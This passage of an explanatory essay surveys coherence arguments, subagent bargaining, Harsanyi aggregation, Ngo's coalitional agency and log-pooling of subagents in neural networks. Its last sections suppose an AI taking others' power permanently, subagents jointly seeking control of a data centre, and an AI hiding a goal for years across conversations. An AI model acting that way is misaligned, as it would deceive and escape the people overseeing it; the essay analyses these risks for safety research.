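He changed his mind after discussions with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* presents their disagreement. Wentworth's side is that systems controlling valuable resources tend to be hard to exploit, because competition removes the ones that aren't, but that no similar pressure keeps them from depending on history. The reply is that a system that depends on history misses gains it could have had without giving anything up. Both sides seem partly right. Missing a gain puts a system at a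 competitive disadvantage only if a competitor takes it, but a sufficiently capable agent might notice the gain without any competitor.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell describe how subagents could capture such gains. John and David share a pizza, and each can veto any change of topping. They value three of the toppings as follows.

| Topping | Value to John | Value to David |
|---|---|---|
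| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they can only get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, John vetoes the first step and David vetoes the second. They could agree to allow both steps, and each would gain 1.

The agreement has to account for how often each swap comes up. Suppose John and David expect 10 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 20 chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni. If they allow every swap, John gains 20 × 2 − 10 × 1 = 30, while David gains 10 × 2 − 20 × 1 = 0, so David has no reason to sign. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing. When John and David sign, John gives up his veto, and a coin toss decides whether David gives up his. On average they then make 10 swaps of each kind, and each expects to gain 10. If David gives up his veto, they rank pepperoni above anchovy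 and anchovy above mushroom. If he keeps it, they still won't swap anchovy for pepperoni or the reverse, but their choices fit a utility function that gives those two toppings the same value.

Wentworth and Lorell list several weak points in their own argument. John and David need similar expectations about which swaps will come up, and the value of a topping can change as they learn more or run out of time to trade. Their agreement needs enforcement, like the one between P and Q in the first section.

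*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* disputes the conclusion that agents with gaps do worse. It proves that an agent with a rule much like Thornley's can keep its gaps and never follow a plan that is worse, by its own preferences, than another it could have followed. If no new options appear, the rule fills in none of the gaps, however many choices the agent makes. The article compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it still has no preference between the two.

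Coherence arguments don't force a capable agent to fill every gap in its preferences. One critic replied that whoever can build an agent with incomplete preferences could just as easily build one with complete preferences, which would need no special rule. That may be true, but the outcome would then depend on which kind developers choose to build.

### Alice, Bob and the cake

If subagents do merge into a single expected utility maximizer, a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 limits what it can want. Suppose that each member of a group maximizes expected utility, that the group does too, and that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose also that the group prefers X to Y whenever at least one member does and no member prefers Y. Then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities,

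U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

with positive weights.

Ngo uses a cake example to argue that this is too restrictive. Alice and Bob each care only about how many cakes they get, and every extra cake is worth as much to them as the last. If they have ten cakes and Alice gets a of them, the merged agent maximizes

w₁a + w₂(10 − a).

Alice gets all ten cakes if w₁ is larger, and Bob gets them all if w₂ is larger. If the weights are equal, every division has the same value, so the merged agent might choose any of them, and a tiny bribe from an outsider could make it take away all of Bob's cakes. A coin toss would be fair, but an expected utility maximizer can't prefer the toss to both of its possible results, because the value of the toss is an average of the values of those results. Whoever loses the toss also has a strong incentive to break the deal.

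The example assumes that each additional cake is worth as much as the last. If n cakes are instead worth √n to both Alice and Bob, a merged agent that weights them equally gives them five each.

A reader also pointed out that even the original Alice and Bob might welcome an all-or-nothing deal. Suppose they will have $12 between them, and there is an even chance that cakes will cost $1 for Alice and $2 for Bob, or the reverse. If they always split the money equally, each can expect (6 + 3)/2 = 4.5 cakes on average. If they spend it all on whoever has the cheaper cakes, each has an even chance of getting 12 cakes, for an average of 6.

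Ngo accepted this but said such deals fail when the bargaining is less than ideal. Alice and Bob each have a reason to lie about their costs. Once they learn whose cakes are cheaper, the one who will get nothing has a reason to leave. An outsider could also sell the merged agent cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, which would divert Bob's share of the money to her. Managers who slant the information they pass on and ministers who break coalition agreements cause the same kinds of problems.

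### Bargains that could last

Ngo's alternative is coalitional agency, in which subagents agree on a way of making decisions instead of merging their utilities. Each subagent does best by following the agreed method honestly. For example, Alice cuts a cake and Bob chooses a piece. Alice does best by cutting pieces she values equally, and she needs neither information nor a promise from Bob. For a whole mind, Ngo suggests betting markets to settle what the agent believes, auctions to decide which subagent's plan it carries out, and votes to settle its values.

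Ngo admits that such procedures are hard to design, and that the whole agent may have no clear beliefs or goals of its own. The three-person committee in the first section, for example, had circular preferences even though each member voted honestly. Ngo hopes that subagents would bargain their way to a procedure whose market prices and votes could count as the whole agent's beliefs and goals, but nobody has shown that they would.

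*Coalitional agency* makes three assumptions. First, the agent's goals behave like subagents that understand their situation and protect themselves. Second, the agent has a goal of making its other goals simpler and more systematic, and it bargains with them over this. Third, outside incentives affect each goal's bargaining power but don't dominate the agent's behaviour.

The assumption about outside incentives is hard to reconcile with how developers currently train AI systems. Gradient descent changes every part of a network, and no part can block the change. Ngo recognizes this difficulty, so he lists ways future AI systems might influence their own training. Until they can do so reliably, coalitional agency describes teams of agents or much more advanced systems better than it describes a network in training.

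It is also unclear what would make the bargains binding, since an agent may come to know more and consider its earlier promises foolish. Ngo tentatively suggests that an agent that breaks its past self's promises gives its future self no reason to keep the promises it makes now, so agents may find it worthwhile to become loyal to themselves. Repeated dealing may help workers and owners on German company boards in a similar way. But the owners can punish a broken promise by not buying the next machine, while a past self can't punish anyone.

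Even a weak subagent might have influence in such a coalition. Ngo imagines an AI in which one part shares human values and could warn people about the others. That part might gain bargaining power from this ability without using it, just as policing deters most worker bees from trying to lay eggs.

### When every part gains

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) ask when joining a larger agent benefits every subagent. They describe a subagent by the probability it gives to each outcome, and treat a higher probability as a stronger preference. The subagent's score for an outcome is the logarithm of that probability. A subagent benefits if, by its own scores, the combined agent's outcomes average higher than the outcomes it would produce alone. They chose this measure because developers train language models to maximize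 the log-probability of text.

Suppose two subagents influence what an agent eats.

| | Curry | Pizza | Pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| First subagent | 16% | 1% | 83% |
| Second subagent | 1% | 16% | 83% |
| Logarithmic pool | 4.4% | 4.4% | 91.2% |
| Simple average | 8.5% | 8.5% | 83% |

A logarithmic pool with equal weights multiplies the two probabilities for each dish, takes the square root and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The square roots are 4 each for curry and pizza and 83 for pasta, which total 91. Each subagent's average score is −0.494 alone and −0.453 in the pool, so both benefit. With the simple average, each scores −0.702, so both do worse than alone.

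Lee and colleagues prove that this difference holds in general. Under simple averaging, no subagent can benefit unless another loses. Averaging amounts to picking one subagent at random and letting it decide. In Chawla and colleagues' account, the language models that seem to have several rankings also behave this way. Logarithmic pooling can benefit every subagent, but only if there are at least three possible outcomes. With two, the pooled probability always lies between the subagents' own probabilities. If one subagent gives an outcome 90% and the other gives it 60%, the pooled probability is below 90%, so the first subagent loses.

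For some sets of subagents, no choice of weights benefits every subagent. A subagent can also benefit while a part of it loses, just as a political party may gain from joining a coalition that one of its factions dislikes.

The gain in the food example comes from choosing the shared favourite more often. A subagent that ate pasta every day would score −0.186, which is better than it does in the pool. So the theorem applies to subagents that act at random according to their own probabilities, and is less relevant to those that pick their favourite every time.

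Lee and colleagues also apply their mathematics to the Waluigi effect, in which, according to some users, training a model to be friendly can make it easier to bring out a hostile character. In the mathematical model, if developers strengthen one friendly tendency while keeping overall behaviour close to what it was, either another friendly tendency must weaken or an opposing one must grow stronger to offset the change. But Lee and colleagues say that these tendencies needn't correspond to anything identifiable inside a real network. The theorem therefore describes what would happen if a model had such parts, but it can't establish whether a model has them.

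### Powerful and dangerous without unity

A system with internal conflict can still be powerful. Large companies can dominate their industries even while their divisions feud. A comment under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues similarly that an AI agent that is less coherent than another but sufficiently more intelligent may be able to take away the other's power permanently. The agent could make itself more coherent first, but it might gain more by putting that effort into its goals.

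Disagreement among the parts doesn't necessarily protect outsiders either, because parts with different final goals can share intermediate ones. Britain fought most of the Second World War under a coalition of parties that opposed each other before and afterwards. Two subagents that disagree about how to use a data centre may still agree that they should control it. On German company boards, managers and workers may both prefer to keep money in the firm at the shareholders' expense, even though they bargain against each other over pay.

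Conflict could also cause harm directly. Hägele and colleagues, who measured how much of a model's error varies between attempts, suggested that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. Their example was an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown. The critique disputes that their experiments support this prediction, but such an accident would be serious. The more people rely on an AI system, the more damage it can do by failing to carry out even a good plan.

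Some dangerous plans require great unity. An AI that wanted to hide a goal for years would have to hide it in every conversation, including those where people were trying to get it to reveal the goal. One researcher who trains models to keep secrets expects that people will still be able to extract the secrets fairly easily, and sees no reason why smarter models would be much better at hiding them. If that is right, internal division would make long-term deception harder. It would do less to prevent an AI from causing harm quickly or openly.
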